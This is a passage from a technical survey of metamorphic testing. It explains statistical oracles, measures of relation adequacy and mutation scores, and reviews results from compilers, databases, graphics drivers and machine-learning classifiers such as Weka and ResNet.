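| Take two tablets an hour | no | 0.33 | missed fault | violation |
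| Do not take these tablets | no | 0.20 | violation | violation |

With a loose threshold of 0.3, the test raises no false alarms but misses two of the three dangerous answers. A strict threshold of 0.8 catches all three but also flags two harmless rewordings. At 0.5, the test makes both kinds of mistake: it passes the ten tablets and flags the mealtimes. No threshold can separate the good answers from the bad ones, because a harmless one-word change and a dangerous one get the same score.

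Scores that compare meanings instead of words produce fewer such ties, but the tester still has to choose a threshold. To do this, the tester can have people label a few hundred pairs of answers as matching or conflicting, count how often each possible threshold flags a matching pair or misses a conflicting one, and choose according to which mistake is worse. The labels are valid only for similar material. Zheng and colleagues report that the quality of such comparisons varied substantially between languages in a validation study.

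It is often better to avoid comparing free text. A script could reduce each answer in the table to a dose, an interval and a condition, and compare those exactly. Zheng and colleagues describe the same idea for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking flights. The ReliabilityBench benchmark compares end states instead of the agent's text, so two runs match if they result in the same booking.

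### Outputs that vary at random

Simulations and language models can give different outputs for the same input, which makes exact comparison unreliable. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 90 per cent of the time and "no" the rest, and a paraphrase doesn't change these rates. If the tester asks each version once, the answers will differ in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent of cases. A violation rate of 18 per cent would therefore not show that the paraphrase affected the model. To find this baseline, the tester can ask the original question twice and count how often the answers differ.

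Guderlei and Mayer proposed a more thorough solution, statistical metamorphic testing, in 2007. The tester runs the program many times on the source input and many times on the follow-up input, then uses a statistical test to decide whether the expected relation holds between properties of the two sets of outputs, such as their averages.

Suppose a program simulates a doctors' waiting room, and swapping the names of two equally fast doctors should not affect the average wait. The wait varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. With 100 runs for each version, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of about 1.4 minutes. A test at the usual 5 per cent level reports a violation only if the averages differ by more than about 2.8 minutes. If a fault adds one minute to the wait in one version, the test will detect it only about 11 per cent of the time.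 With 10,000 runs for each version, the threshold drops to about 0.28 minutes, and the test will almost always detect the fault.

The 5 per cent level also means that a correct program will fail one test in 20 by chance, so a tester who checks 100 valid relations should expect about five false positives. A stricter level reduces that number, but the tests will miss more faults unless the tester adds runs. A test that compares averages also won't detect a fault that changes only how widely the waits vary. *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a literature review, points out that statistical oracles can be wrong and cannot decide whether any single test case has passed. For agents, Zheng and colleagues describe AgentAssay, a tool that adds "inconclusive" as a third verdict, which seems sensible when runs are too expensive to repeat many times.

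Testers can also use statistics to decide when to stop. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022) starts from one taxpayer and keeps generating related ones, for example with an income of 12,000 dollars instead of 10,000, until enough tests have passed to accept that the pass probability is above a chosen level. It then uses the passed and failed tests as training data to learn what the failing cases have in common, which gives the programmer an idea of where to look.

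### Few but different relations

More relations mean more test runs and more violations to inspect. Duque-Torres and Pfahl (2023) warn in *Towards a Complete Metamorphic Testing Pipeline* that the number of test cases may grow exponentially with the number of relations. This applies only if the tester chains relations in every combination. If each relation is applied to each source input separately, the number of tests grows linearly, but even that produces too many tests with 25,168 relations for *grep*.

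Most of those relations are also very similar. Fu and colleagues found at most four different kinds of connection between outputs for *grep*, and the same was true of their baggage and phone-charge programs. In their experiments, they detected a larger share of planted faults as they increased k, the number of different relations required for each source input, but each additional relation helped less than the one before. Relations beyond the first two or three, depending on how they had chosen the source inputs, added little.

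Their adequacy score combines relations and inputs. For each part of the program that the tests should reach, they consider the inputs that reach it, choose the one with the most relations, count those relations up to k, and divide by k. The test suite's score is the average over all parts. Suppose k is 3 and a program has four parts. If the best inputs for the first three have 3, 2 and 1 relations, and no input reaches the fourth, the score is (1 + 2/3 + 1/3 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. From the scores for each part, the tester can see that the fourth needs an input and the third needs more relations.

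During these experiments, Fu and colleagues also found a fault they had not planted. One of the programs they tested, which splits text into units, failed to check for a closing quotation mark. Researchers had used the program as a test subject in many studies, but the fault had gone unnoticed for more than a decade.

Combining relations can also reduce the number of tests. For sine, replacing x with π − x and then reversing the sign gives sin(x − π) = −sin x, which checks two of the earlier relations with a single follow-up input. Li and colleagues found in experiments that combined relations usually detected faults more efficiently than separate ones. But a combined relation can miss a fault when errors cancel out. A program that returns the cosine by mistake breaks both of the original relations on nearly every input, yet it satisfies the combined one on every input, because cos(x − π)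 = −cos x.

A tester can measure more directly whether a set of relations is good enough by planting many small faults, one per copy of the program, and counting how many of these copies, called mutants, violate a relation. Some faults don't change the program's output, so no test can catch them and a person has to remove those mutants. Fu and colleagues removed 135 of 1,379 mutants of *grep* for this reason. *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026) develops a score based on mutants for scientific software, although its 12 test programs are deliberately small.

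A mutation score depends on the faults the tester thought to plant, and small coding errors may not represent a trained model's errors well. But unlike a count of relations, the score can expose consistent errors. If the sin 3x program is among the mutants, it will survive, and the tester will know to add an anchor.

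## Results in ordinary software

When faults are planted, testers can also compare relations with an oracle, because the original program supplies the correct outputs. On small programs, a handful of relations did almost as well as an oracle. Testers can't make this comparison for real bugs, but they have used relations to find hundreds of them in compilers and databases.

### The 2014 experiment

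In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014) used five Java programs of 153 to 929 lines. The programs find a point's nearest neighbours, simplify a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of states), pack items into several knapsacks for the highest profit, multiply matrices that are mostly zeros, and choose sets that together cover a collection. A tool made small edits to these programs, such as replacing one arithmetic operator with another, to produce 4,733 mutants.

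Computer science students with no practical experience of testing devised the relations. After three hours of training, each student worked alone for up to 90 minutes per program and found between two and six relations on average. Together they found 99 different valid relations and 11 invalid ones, which the trainers discarded, usually after less than a minute's reading.

Liu and colleagues compared the relations with two benchmarks, both of which ran 1,000 random inputs on every mutant. The first had no oracle, so it detected a fault only if the mutant crashed. The second compared each output with that of the original program. Metamorphic testing was also limited to 1,000 inputs, counting source and follow-up inputs together, so it could not outperform the benchmarks by running the programs more often.

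The score shows how much of the gap between the two benchmarks the relations closed:

score = (mutants caught by relations − mutants caught by crashes) / (mutants caught with the oracle − mutants caught by crashes)

If crashes reveal 300 mutants, the oracle 700 and the relations 660, the score is 360/400 = 0.9.

| Program | Mutants | Valid relations | Score with all relations | Relations needed for 0.9, on average |
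|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 698 | 16 | 0.96 | 5 |
| Finite automaton | 1,660 | 16 | 1.03 | 4 |
| Knapsacks | 1,905 | 27 | 1.02 | 4 |
| Sparse matrices | 212 | 22 | 1.18 | 3 |
| Set cover | 258 | 18 | 1.00 | 6 |

Scores above 1 are possible because the follow-up inputs caught some mutants that the 1,000 random inputs missed. A score of 1 therefore means that the relations caught as many mutants as an oracle with a limited set of inputs, which may not be all of them.

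Of the 99 relations, 19 scored at least 0.9 on their own, but 14 scored less than 0.1. In 30 of 51 cases, one student's relations for a program together scored at least 0.9. Pooled relations from three students averaged at least 0.9 for every program.

Liu and colleagues suspected that the weakest sets of relations were weak because their members were too alike. They asked four people with experience of metamorphic testing to group the relations by similarity. The four disagreed considerably. For the automaton program, one made 4 groups out of 16 relations and another made 13. Even so, relations drawn from different groups caught more mutants overall than the same number drawn at random, and the results varied less from one draw to the next. Both improvements were statistically significant in 14 of the 20 combinations of person and program. The published significance tests don't measure the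 size of the gain, so it is hard to say how much effort a tester should put into choosing diverse relations.

The students' relations also exposed three real faults in the original programs, before anyone had planted any. In the knapsack program, which came from a published book of algorithms, one line added an item's weight instead of its profit. The matrix program set the wrong element of an array. Seventeen of the 22 relations for that program exposed this fault, and nine of the ten students assigned to it had found at least one of those 17.

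The programs were small, each did one job, and their specifications were clear enough for students to understand in an afternoon. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that larger systems may need more relations. Their choice of faults is probably a more serious limit. Each mutant contained one small edit, which tends to break a program's symmetry. A programmer who misunderstands the task may make the same mistake throughout the program, which is more likely to produce consistent errors like those of the sin 3x program.

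Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect a few relations to be enough. They assume that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, and so treat the correct function and the faulty one as polynomials of degree 3 at most. Two different polynomials of this kind agree on at most three inputs. If there are a million possible inputs, a single randomly chosen input with a known answer will expose the fault at least 99.9997 per cent of the time. The argument then treats each known answer as the counterpart of a relation, but many wrong functions can also satisfy a relation. The argument therefore explains why known answers are good at exposing faults, while the evidence that relations perform well comes from the experiment.

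### Relations and assertions

Programmers already use assertions to check programs without an oracle, which takes less work than metamorphic testing. An assertion is a condition in the source code that must hold whenever a run reaches it. Unlike a metamorphic relation, it applies to one run at a time.

In *An Empirical Comparison between Direct and Indirect Test Result Checking Approaches* (2006), Hu, Zhang and colleagues had 38 graduate students apply both methods to three open-source Java programs. One program searches a text for a pattern, one evaluates logical expressions, and one is part of a household budgeting application. The researchers compared the methods using the same test inputs and 576 mutants, which are copies of the programs with small deliberate changes. They had already removed the mutants that behaved exactly like the original.

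| Program | Average student, relations | Average student, assertions | All students, relations | All students, assertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | 60% | 40% | 98% | 81% |
| Logical expressions | 63% | 39% | 95% | 78% |
| Budgeting component | 59% | 37% | 83% | 63% |

The percentages are shares of mutants caught. Relations caught more mutants than assertions on all three programs, even though the students wrote only about three to five relations per program, compared with seven to eleven assertions. Relations also took longer to write and apply, although most students had used assertions before and none had used relations. Liu and colleagues cite a later comparison in which relations also found more faults but took more effort.

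An average student still missed about 40 per cent of the mutants, and much of the variation in results came from the choice of relation. Suppose the search program returns a position one place too far to the right, so that a search for "cat" in "the cat sat" gives 5 instead of 4, counting from 0. This result passes an assertion that the position lies within the text. The program also satisfies the relation that adding words to the end of the text must not move the first match. Another relation requires that, after everything before the reported match is cut off, a second search returns position 0. Here the cut leaves "at sat", which doesn't contain "cat", so the program violates the relation.

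Four students used only the relation about adding words to the end. They caught at most 60 per cent of the mutants, however many inputs they tried. Some students who used the cutting relation, or another strong one, caught over 80 per cent with just four source inputs.

### Compilers

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions and usually optimises the code, rearranging it to run faster. A faulty compiler may crash, which is easy to notice. It may also miscompile the program, silently producing instructions that don't match the source code. A programmer whose program then goes wrong will look for the mistake in their own code.

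Nobody can readily say what the right instructions are for a large program, but two programs that must behave alike are easy to make. Le, Afshari and Su, in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (2014), introduced a method that relies on code that a given input never executes:

1. Compile a program without optimisation, run it on an input, and record its output and the statements that ran.
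2. Delete some of the statements that did not run, chosen at random.
3. Compile the altered program at several levels of optimisation.
4. Run each result on the same input and compare its output with the recorded one.

Deleting statements that the program doesn't execute on a given input cannot change its behaviour on that input, but may change it on others, hence the name "equivalence modulo inputs". The compiler has to produce code that works for every input, so it analyses the unexecuted statements too, and removing them can change how it optimises the statements that do run.

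One of the altered programs came from the test suite of GCC, a widely used compiler. It had a function with ten checks, each of which would abort the run if a value was wrong. All the values were correct, so none of the aborts ran, and Le and colleagues' tool, Orion, deleted five of them. This made the function short enough for Clang, the LLVM project's C compiler, to copy it into the place that called it. One optimisation then turned the handling of a three-byte record into a single four-byte read. Because that read went past the end of the record, another optimisation treated it as undefined and left out the instructions needed to fill the record correctly. The developer who repaired the fault called it "very, very concerning when I got to the root cause".

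In eleven months, Le and colleagues filed 195 reports on GCC and LLVM. Developers confirmed 147 of them as separate bugs and had fixed 110 by March 2014. Another 35 reports were duplicates, and 13 had no reply yet. Of the confirmed bugs, 95 were miscompilations, 33 were crashes and 19 concerned slow or endless compilation. Only the miscompilations required a metamorphic relation to detect, but the altered programs also helped trigger the other bugs, and none of the original programs had triggered any.

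The same research group then built Athena, which looks for more elaborate alterations than random deletion. *Finding Deep Compiler Bugs via Guided Stochastic Program Mutation* (Le, Sun and Su, 2015) reports that it found 72 bugs in 19 months, of which developers fixed 68. The group's tool Hermes also alters code that runs. *Finding Compiler Bugs via Live Code Mutation* (Sun, Le and Su, 2016) reports 168 confirmed bugs in 13 months, 132 of them fixed.

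UC Davis' *EMI Project* page reports a total of 1,602 bugs in GCC and LLVM, of which 1,007 have been fixed. The count dates from 2018 or earlier, since Su (2018) gave the same two numbers in a mailing-list message, *Testing compiler reliability using Csmith*. It probably includes bugs that the group found by other methods, some of which the page also lists.

In *Compiler Optimization Testing Based on Optimization-Guided Equivalence Transformations* (2025), Wu, Zheng and colleagues test compilers with other exact relations. They rewrite loops in the source code as a compiler would, for example by moving a calculation out of the loop when its result never changes, and check that the program's output stays the same. In a preliminary trial they found five bugs that developers confirmed, three in GCC and two in LLVM. They chose relations over comparing several compilers because compilers can share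 a bug and because features that differ between compilers cause false alarms.

It is less clear how much such bugs matter to ordinary programmers. All but four of Le and colleagues' 195 reports came from random C programs generated by a tool called Csmith. At least one bug they reported, in GCC, was important, because people later ran into it when compiling the video player MPlayer. But *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019), which examines bugs found with randomly generated programs, suggests that some would change a program's behaviour only in very specific circumstances.

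The counts also don't show how many bugs the tests missed. Liu and colleagues could calculate the share of faults their tests found because they knew how many they had planted, but nobody knows how many bugs GCC contains. *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing* (2025) describes a GCC miscompilation that goes back to code from 2006 or earlier, so every testing method had missed it for nearly two decades. Mathematical proof has a better record where it is feasible. Le and colleagues also tested CompCert, a compiler for part of the C language, and found no bugs in its central components, which have been mathematically proved correct.

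### Databases

A row silently missing from a database query's result is as hard to catch as a miscompilation, because the user ran the query to find out which rows exist. SQLancer, a testing tool by Manuel Rigger and Zhendong Su, checks such results against other results from the same database. In *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning*, Rigger and Su (2020) split one query into three.

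Suppose a table lists Anna, aged 30, Ben, aged 50, and Carla, whose age is missing. In SQL, the condition "age > 40" is true for Ben, false for Anna and unknown for Carla. SQLancer runs one query for the rows where the condition is true, one for those where it is false and one for those where it is unknown. Together, the results must contain exactly the rows that the database returns without the condition. If Carla appears in none of the three results, the database has a bug. A test of this kind revealed that MySQL left out a row when it combined two tables.

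Partitioning does not check whether a row is in the right part. A database that wrongly treated "greater than" as "greater than or equal to" in every query would put a 40-year-old among the people over 40 and leave them out of the other two parts. The three parts would still add up to the whole table, so the test would pass.

SQLancer can also rewrite a query to keep the database from taking shortcuts. To find people over 40 quickly, a database may use an index, which works like the index of a book. The rewritten query makes the database check the condition on every row, and SQLancer counts the rows that meet it. That count must equal the number of rows the ordinary query returns. The comparison can catch faults in the shortcuts, but it misses the "greater than" fault too, since the database would evaluate the condition in the same wrong way for both queries.

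With partitioning, Rigger and Su found 175 bugs in systems such as MySQL, SQLite, TiDB and CockroachDB, and developers fixed 125 of them. As with compilers, relations account for only some of the bugs, in this case the 77 that produced wrong answers. The rest caused crashes or unexpected error messages. Rigger (2022) reported more than 450 bugs found with SQLancer, but the tool also has a method that isn't metamorphic. In *Testing Database Engines via Pivoted Query Synthesis*, Rigger and Su (2020) choose a row, write a query that must return it, and check that it does. The tester therefore knows one part of the correct answer in advance. That method found 96 bugs, 78 of which developers fixed.

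Database companies took an interest early on. The slides for *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning* quote Cockroach Labs, the maker of CockroachDB, as saying that it could not use Postgres as an oracle because the two systems interpret some queries slightly differently. *Mining for logic bugs in the Citus extension to Postgres with SQLancer* (2020) is an account by a developer team at Citus Data, which was most interested in the partitioning method. According to Citus Data, SQLancer's creators released it while it was still a prototype because so many companies and developers wanted it.

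### Graphics drivers

A graphics driver also contains a compiler, which translates shaders (small programs that calculate the colours of an image's pixels). *A Survey of Modern Compiler Fuzzing* (2023) describes how researchers extended methods first developed for GCC and LLVM to shader compilers and deep learning compilers.

GraphicsFuzz, a tool that began at Imperial College London, applies the idea to graphics drivers. It draws an image with a shader, alters the shader in ways that should not affect the picture, and draws the image again. For example, it may add code under a condition that is never true, or wrap existing code in a loop that runs once. If an object vanishes or changes colour, the driver is probably at fault.

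The comparison is less strict than for an ordinary compiler. Graphics standards leave some of the rounding to the manufacturer, so two correct images can differ slightly, and the tester has to allow for that. The test can therefore miss a fault that shifts a few pixels by one shade, but it will still detect a missing object. After a violation, GraphicsFuzz undoes as many of its alterations as it can while the images still differ. The developer then receives two nearly identical shaders that produce visibly different pictures.

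### Why these tests succeeded

Exact relations matter more as the number of tests grows. Le and colleagues generated millions of altered programs, perhaps tens of millions. If one deletion in 10,000 had changed the program's correct output, ten million tests would have produced about 1,000 false positives, five times the number of reports they filed. Deleting unexecuted code is safe as long as the original program behaves the same way every time and contains no undefined behaviour, the C standard's term for mistakes after which a compiler may do anything. Wu and colleagues filter out programs that break either condition before they begin.

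Testers need large numbers of test programs because mature compilers seldom fail. By the formula for the violation rate, a fault that shows up in one metamorphic group in a million takes about three million groups to find with 95 per cent confidence. Le and colleagues used Csmith to generate programs automatically and made about eight variants of each. They did most of the work on two computers. Their tool, Orion, had only about 1,500 lines of code because most of the software it needed already existed.

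A violation is useful to a developer only if the program that triggers it is small enough to study. The random programs averaged 4,590 lines, so Le and colleagues used tools that keep removing code as long as the violation persists. They reduced the program that exposed the Clang bug to about a dozen lines. They also applied Orion to a number of real open-source projects and found many inconsistencies, but managed to shrink only one of them, a crash, into a usable report. Researchers are still looking for better ways to shrink failing programs, as in *SimP* (2026).

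Shrinking a valid program can make it invalid, so Le and colleagues had to check for undefined behaviour again at that stage. A developer could then run the small, valid program, see the same failure, trace it to particular lines of the compiler, and correct them. The violation does not show which optimisation went wrong, but the developer can follow the compiler's steps in its source code.

These results still depend on people who are willing and able to fix the bugs. In *200 Compiler Bugs*, an account of testing with Csmith, Regehr writes that for most compilers other than GCC and LLVM, the bottleneck was either preparing good reports or the compiler team's capacity to fix the bugs. Le and colleagues reported more bugs for GCC than for LLVM partly because GCC's developers answered faster. Le's team also found many bugs in Intel's compiler, but stopped testing it because they had no direct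 contact with its developers.

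## Testing classifiers and the code that trains them

A learning algorithm has an exact definition, even when the task people use it for does not. Testers can therefore look for bugs in the code that trains a classifier if they treat the training data as part of the input. They change the training cases, the case to be classified, or both, then train again and compare the new prediction with the original.

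### A nearest-neighbour classifier by hand

A nearest-neighbour classifier measures the distance from a new case to every training case, takes the k nearest, and returns the most common label among them. Suppose k is 3, the new case is at (2, 3), and there are five training cases:

| Training case | Label | First feature | Second feature | Distance from the new case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | blue | 3 | 3 | 1 |
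| B | red | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| C | red | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| D | blue | 7 | 4 | 5.1 |
| E | red | 8 | 11 | 10 |

The nearest three are A, B and C, so the program should answer "red" by two votes to one.

Shuffling the rows changes none of the distances, so the answer should stay the same unless a tie in distance makes the order matter. Suppose a sixth case, F, is blue and lies at (2, 0). It is 3 away from the new case, as far as C, and only one of them can have the third vote. A program that takes whichever comes first in the file will answer "red" or "blue" depending on the order of the rows. If the algorithm's definition doesn't say how to break ties, the program is correct, and the tester has to avoid ties or accept either answer.

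It is safer to swap the two features in both the training cases and the new case. The distance formula then adds the same squares in a different order, so every distance stays the same. The rows stay in place, so the classifier breaks ties as before. If the tester forgets to swap the new case's features, B's distance changes from 2 to about 3.2, and any violation may be the tester's mistake.

Adding a second copy of A to the training data makes the nearest three A, its copy and B, so the answer changes to "blue". The code is correct. Repeating a case can change the answer even though it may seem to add no information, so the relation is false. The relation does hold for k = 1, where A decides the answer with or without a copy. For larger k, the tester can instead duplicate every case that has the predicted label. Here that means copying all the red cases, which can only push blue ones out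 of the vote.

Removing an entire class other than the predicted one can change a k-nearest-neighbour classifier's prediction. With k = 7, suppose the votes are three red, two blue and two green. If the tester deletes all the green cases, the next two nearest take their places, and if both are blue, blue wins by four to three. If red had started with four votes, it would have won whichever cases replaced the green ones. The relation that the prediction stays the same therefore holds only when the predicted label has more than half the votes.

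### The first relations for learning programs

Murphy, Kaiser and colleagues set out to list and classify such relations in *Properties of Machine Learning Applications for Use in Metamorphic Testing* (2008). The work grew out of a practical problem that Murphy and Kaiser describe in *Metamorphic Runtime Checking of Non-Testable Programs*. A company had commissioned a program to rank electrical devices by how likely they were to fail, and nobody knew the correct ranking.

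One classification of metamorphic relations has six classes, each based on a change to the input: adding a constant to the numbers, multiplying them by a constant, reordering the items, reversing them, adding an item, and removing one. The output may change, but the tester must be able to predict how. For example, if a program adds up n numbers, increasing each by c must increase the total by nc.

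Accounts of what the 2008 study found do not agree. Srinivasan and Kanewala (2022), in *Data Diversity based Metamorphic Relation Prioritization*, say it found real bugs in three machine learning tools, while the survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) reports that the relations held on three applications. Gao, in *Presentation of Three Metaphoric Testing papers*, reports that MartiRank, a program that learns rules for sorting devices, broke a relation when the testers multiplied all the data by −1, which led them to a bug.

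Murphy and Kaiser later applied the checks to individual functions inside the program. Whenever a chosen function runs, their tool runs it again on altered input and compares the results, using a sandbox so that the extra run doesn't disturb the program. They report finding defects this way that relations on the whole program had missed. That is plausible for classifiers, because an error in an intermediate number often doesn't change the final label.

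### Faults and unmet expectations in Weka

In *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing*, Xie, Ho and colleagues (2010) wrote 11 metamorphic relations specifically for classifiers. They tested two programs in Weka, a popular open-source collection of learning algorithms that other scientific software relies on.

For the nearest-neighbour program, they proved that six of the relations must hold for any k, including reordering the features and duplicating the cases with the predicted label. The other five must hold only for k = 1. One of the six lets the tester rescale "any subset of features", but its proof covers only rescaling all of them. With k = 1 in the example above, multiplying only the first feature by 10 puts A at a distance of 10 and leaves B at 2. Correct code then changes its answer from "blue" to "red" unless it first brings all features to a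 common scale.

Weka's nearest-neighbour program violated none of the six necessary relations. It violated four of the others because it settled ties between labels by returning the one that came first in its list, and because it gave a small probability to labels that never occurred in the training data. Xie and colleagues classed both behaviours as departures from what users expect, not as defects.

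The other program was a naive Bayes classifier. For each label it fits a bell curve to each feature, then combines the curves to find the most probable label for a new case. This program broke relations that Xie and colleagues considered necessary, and the clearest fault was in its rounding. Suppose one feature has the training values 2, 5, 7, 7 and 10. Weka calculates the average gap between the different values, about 2.67, and rounds every value to the nearest multiple of it. The 7s become 8, and so does a new case with the value 9. Adding 1 to every value, including the new case's, should not change the prediction. But the new case, now 10, rounds to 10.67, as does the training value that went from 10 to 11, while the former 7s still round to 8. The new case no longer has the same rounded value as the former 7s, and this sometimes changes the prediction.

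Other violations are harder to call faults. Weka added one to the count of every label, so with eight training cases and six possible labels, a label that never occurred still had a probability of 1 in 14. This violated the relation about adding a feature that carries no information, and Xie and colleagues counted it as a defect. But adding one is a common and deliberate way to avoid probabilities of zero, so whether it is a defect depends on which version of the algorithm Weka is supposed to implement. Xie and colleagues also counted the first-in-the-list rule as a defect here, although they had excused the same rule in the nearest-neighbour program.

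Xie and colleagues made mutants of both programs and ran 300 random source inputs to see how many faults the relations could catch. The relations caught 19 of 24 nearest-neighbour mutants and 20 of 26 naive Bayes mutants. Three of the five surviving nearest-neighbour mutants and four of the six surviving naive Bayes mutants had changes that the tests could not have exposed.

Their detailed results also show that the nearest-neighbour score depended on setting k to 1. The relations that hold for any k caught only nine of the 24 mutants, and the remaining ten detections came from relations that would have raised false alarms at higher values of k.

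One mutant replaced the running total in the distance formula with the latest square, so that only the last feature counted. In the five-case example, the faulty program therefore compares only the second features, ranks A and C first, then D, and predicts "blue". After the tester swaps the features, the program ranks B, A and C first and predicts "red". The change in prediction exposes the bug, although neither prediction would look suspicious alone.

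Cross-validation, the usual check on a classifier, did not make that bug obvious. On simulated data with clearly separated classes, the mutant mislabelled 1.55 per cent of cases, compared with 0.06 per cent for the original program, but a tester who had only the mutant would probably have been satisfied. Five of the naive Bayes mutants had the same error rate as the original, 0.07 per cent, and the relations detected all five.

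### Image classifiers

*Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to two image classifiers. One was a support vector machine that read handwritten digits from 64-pixel images. A support vector machine separates classes by a boundary and scores each image by its position relative to that boundary.

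Its relations follow from its equations. In the linear version, the score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Multiplying an image x by 2 and then by 3 must therefore raise or lower the score in equal steps:

score(2x) − score(x) = score(3x) − score(2x).

The non-linear version uses only the distances between images, so adding the same constant to every pixel of every image must leave the score unchanged. Dwarakanath and colleagues could compare scores to within a millionth.

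The other program was ResNet, a deep neural network that sorts colour photographs into ten classes. Two of its relations are also exact, because the program standardises the brightness of each photograph before classifying it. It must therefore give the same result if the tester standardises or rescales the brightness beforehand. These tests are quick because they run on a trained model.

Two more relations require retraining. In one, the tester reorders the red, green and blue channels of every training and test photograph. In the other, the tester rotates or transposes every photograph. An equally good network exists for the altered data, but training is not guaranteed to find it. Dwarakanath and colleagues therefore measured how much the test loss, which reflects prediction error, varied between versions of the data. For the correct ResNet program, the largest standard deviation was 4.8.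 They reported a bug if a program's largest standard deviation exceeded 9.

The relations caught all 12 faults planted in the support vector machine and 8 of 16 in ResNet, or 71 per cent overall. That figure overstates the detection rate because the 12 faults were really six, each counted for both the linear and non-linear versions. If each is counted once, the relations caught 14 of 22 faults, or 64 per cent. Two of the ResNet faults also only just exceeded the threshold, at 9.1.

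None of the relations caught the faults that altered ResNet's architecture. That makes sense, because a network with a few extra parameters still learns, and it responds to reordered colours much as the intended network would. Comparing its results with and without the reordering won't reveal that the programmer meant to build a different network.

Retraining was also slow. Dwarakanath and colleagues used a tenth of the photographs, yet their 392 training runs took 163 days of computing time. Srinivasan and Kanewala suggest starting with the relations most likely to reveal faults. They rank relations by how much the altered data differs from the original, for example in its outliers or clusters. For ordinary software, a tester might instead favour relations that exercise more of the code, but in machine learning a single input may exercise nearly all of it. In their experiments, ranking by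 differences in the data shortened the time to find a fault by 29 per cent compared with a random order.

### Why a later study caught so few

Saha and Kanewala (2019), in *Fault Detection Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations Developed for Testing Supervised Classifiers*, suspected that the earlier studies had used too few mutants. They applied Xie and colleagues' 11 relations to the same nearest-neighbour program in the same version of Weka, but with 709 mutants. Although the tests ran the altered line in every mutant, the relations detected only 105.

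| Study | Program | Planted faults | Caught | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Nearest neighbour | 24 | 19 | 79% |
| Xie and colleagues | Naive Bayes | 26 | 20 | 77% |
| Dwarakanath and colleagues | Support vector machine | 12 (6 different) | 12 | 100% |
| Dwarakanath and colleagues | ResNet | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| Saha and Kanewala | Nearest neighbour | 709 | 105 | 14.8% |

The result differs from Dwarakanath and colleagues' 71 per cent largely because the two studies used different faults. All the faults in Dwarakanath and colleagues' support vector machine made the program read the labels from the wrong column of the data file. Reordering the pixels puts a different pixel in that column, so the program learns from different "labels" and its scores change. The reordering test was therefore bound to catch every such fault. Saha and Kanewala's mutants included whatever small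 edits two automatic tools could make in six files of code, and many of these edits probably had a much subtler effect.

The studies also compared different outputs. Even a tiny numerical error changes a support vector machine's score, but the nearest-neighbour program returned only a label, so a bug that makes every distance slightly too large may never change the vote that decides it. Saha and Kanewala say they removed mutants equivalent to the original program, but this is hard to do reliably for so many mutants, and some of the 604 surviving mutants may have been harmless on any realistic data.

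Saha and Kanewala describe using ten source inputs per relation, compared with 300 in Xie and colleagues' study, but this explains little of the drop from the earlier study's 79 per cent. The violation rates that Xie and colleagues published imply that ten inputs would still have caught about 16 or 17 of their 19 mutants. Saha and Kanewala attribute the drop to the earlier mutants, which they say came from a selected set of edits and did not represent the possible faults well.

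Their low overall figure, 14.8 per cent, has problems too. It is hard to reconcile with a separate comparison, in which they report catching 43.6 per cent of 100 randomly chosen mutants from one tool and 35.1 per cent of 100 from the other. They also found that the rate fell as they drew larger random samples, but a random 100 should contain, on average, the same share of detectable faults as a random 600. The study is good evidence that the earlier scores do not carry over to other sets of faults, but 14.8 per cent is not a dependable estimate of what these relations catch in general.

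### Deep-learning libraries and model compilers

Most people who train neural networks use a library such as TensorFlow, so one bug in the library can affect many models. *Machine Learning Testing* points out that such a bug may cause no crash, error message or loss of speed. A metamorphic relation can reveal the bug without a second library for comparison.

Convolution, the basic operation of many image networks, shows how. It slides a small grid of weights across an image and, at each position, multiplies the overlapping numbers and adds up the products. Dwarakanath and colleagues give an example with these rows:

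- image: (1, 2, 3), (1, 1, 2), (2, 0, 1)
- weights: (1, 0), (2, 3)
- output: (6, 10), (5, 4)

The 6 in the corner is 1×1 + 2×0 + 1×2 + 1×3. If the tester transposes both the image and the weights, turning their rows into columns, the output must also be transposed, to (6, 5), (10, 4). This identity has been used to justify retraining on transposed photographs, but it can also test a library's convolution directly, in a fraction of a second and without training. The test would miss some faults, such as a convolution that doubled all its outputs.

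A model compiler turns a finished network into fast code for a particular chip. The approach that worked for C compilers and graphics drivers applies here too: the tester compiles two equivalent descriptions of the same network and compares their outputs. Many networks replace negative numbers with zero between layers. In such a network, the tester can double all the weights and constants in one layer and halve the weights in the next, and the final output must not change. Doubling and halving are normally exact in binary, so the comparison needs little or no tolerance if both versions do their sums in the same order.

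Optimising compilers often change the order in which a program adds numbers, which can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 when the program adds from the left and 0.6 when it adds from the right. The tester then needs to allow a tolerance when comparing outputs.

Testing a whole training run is harder still. Dwarakanath and colleagues fixed the random seed, which should have made repeated runs identical, but results on a graphics processor still varied. This violated even the relation that the same program run twice on the same data should give the same result, and they could not tell whether the violation was a bug or came from arithmetic done in a varying order. They suspected NVIDIA's software but could not find the cause, and ran everything on CPUs instead.

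### Invariance tests of the trained model

Rotating both the training and test photographs checks the training code, while rotating only the test photographs checks whether the trained model has an expected property. A model trained only on upright photographs may fail to recognise a cat on its side even if the code is correct.

Dwarakanath and colleagues insist on this distinction because developers almost always blame the training data when a classifier gives a wrong answer. They then collect more data, which wastes money if the fault is in the code, for example if the program reads the wrong column. Dwarakanath and colleagues also criticise an earlier set of relations for mixing the two purposes. One of those relations required a deep network to classify more accurately than a support vector machine, which developers may hope for on a given task but which correct code does not guarantee.

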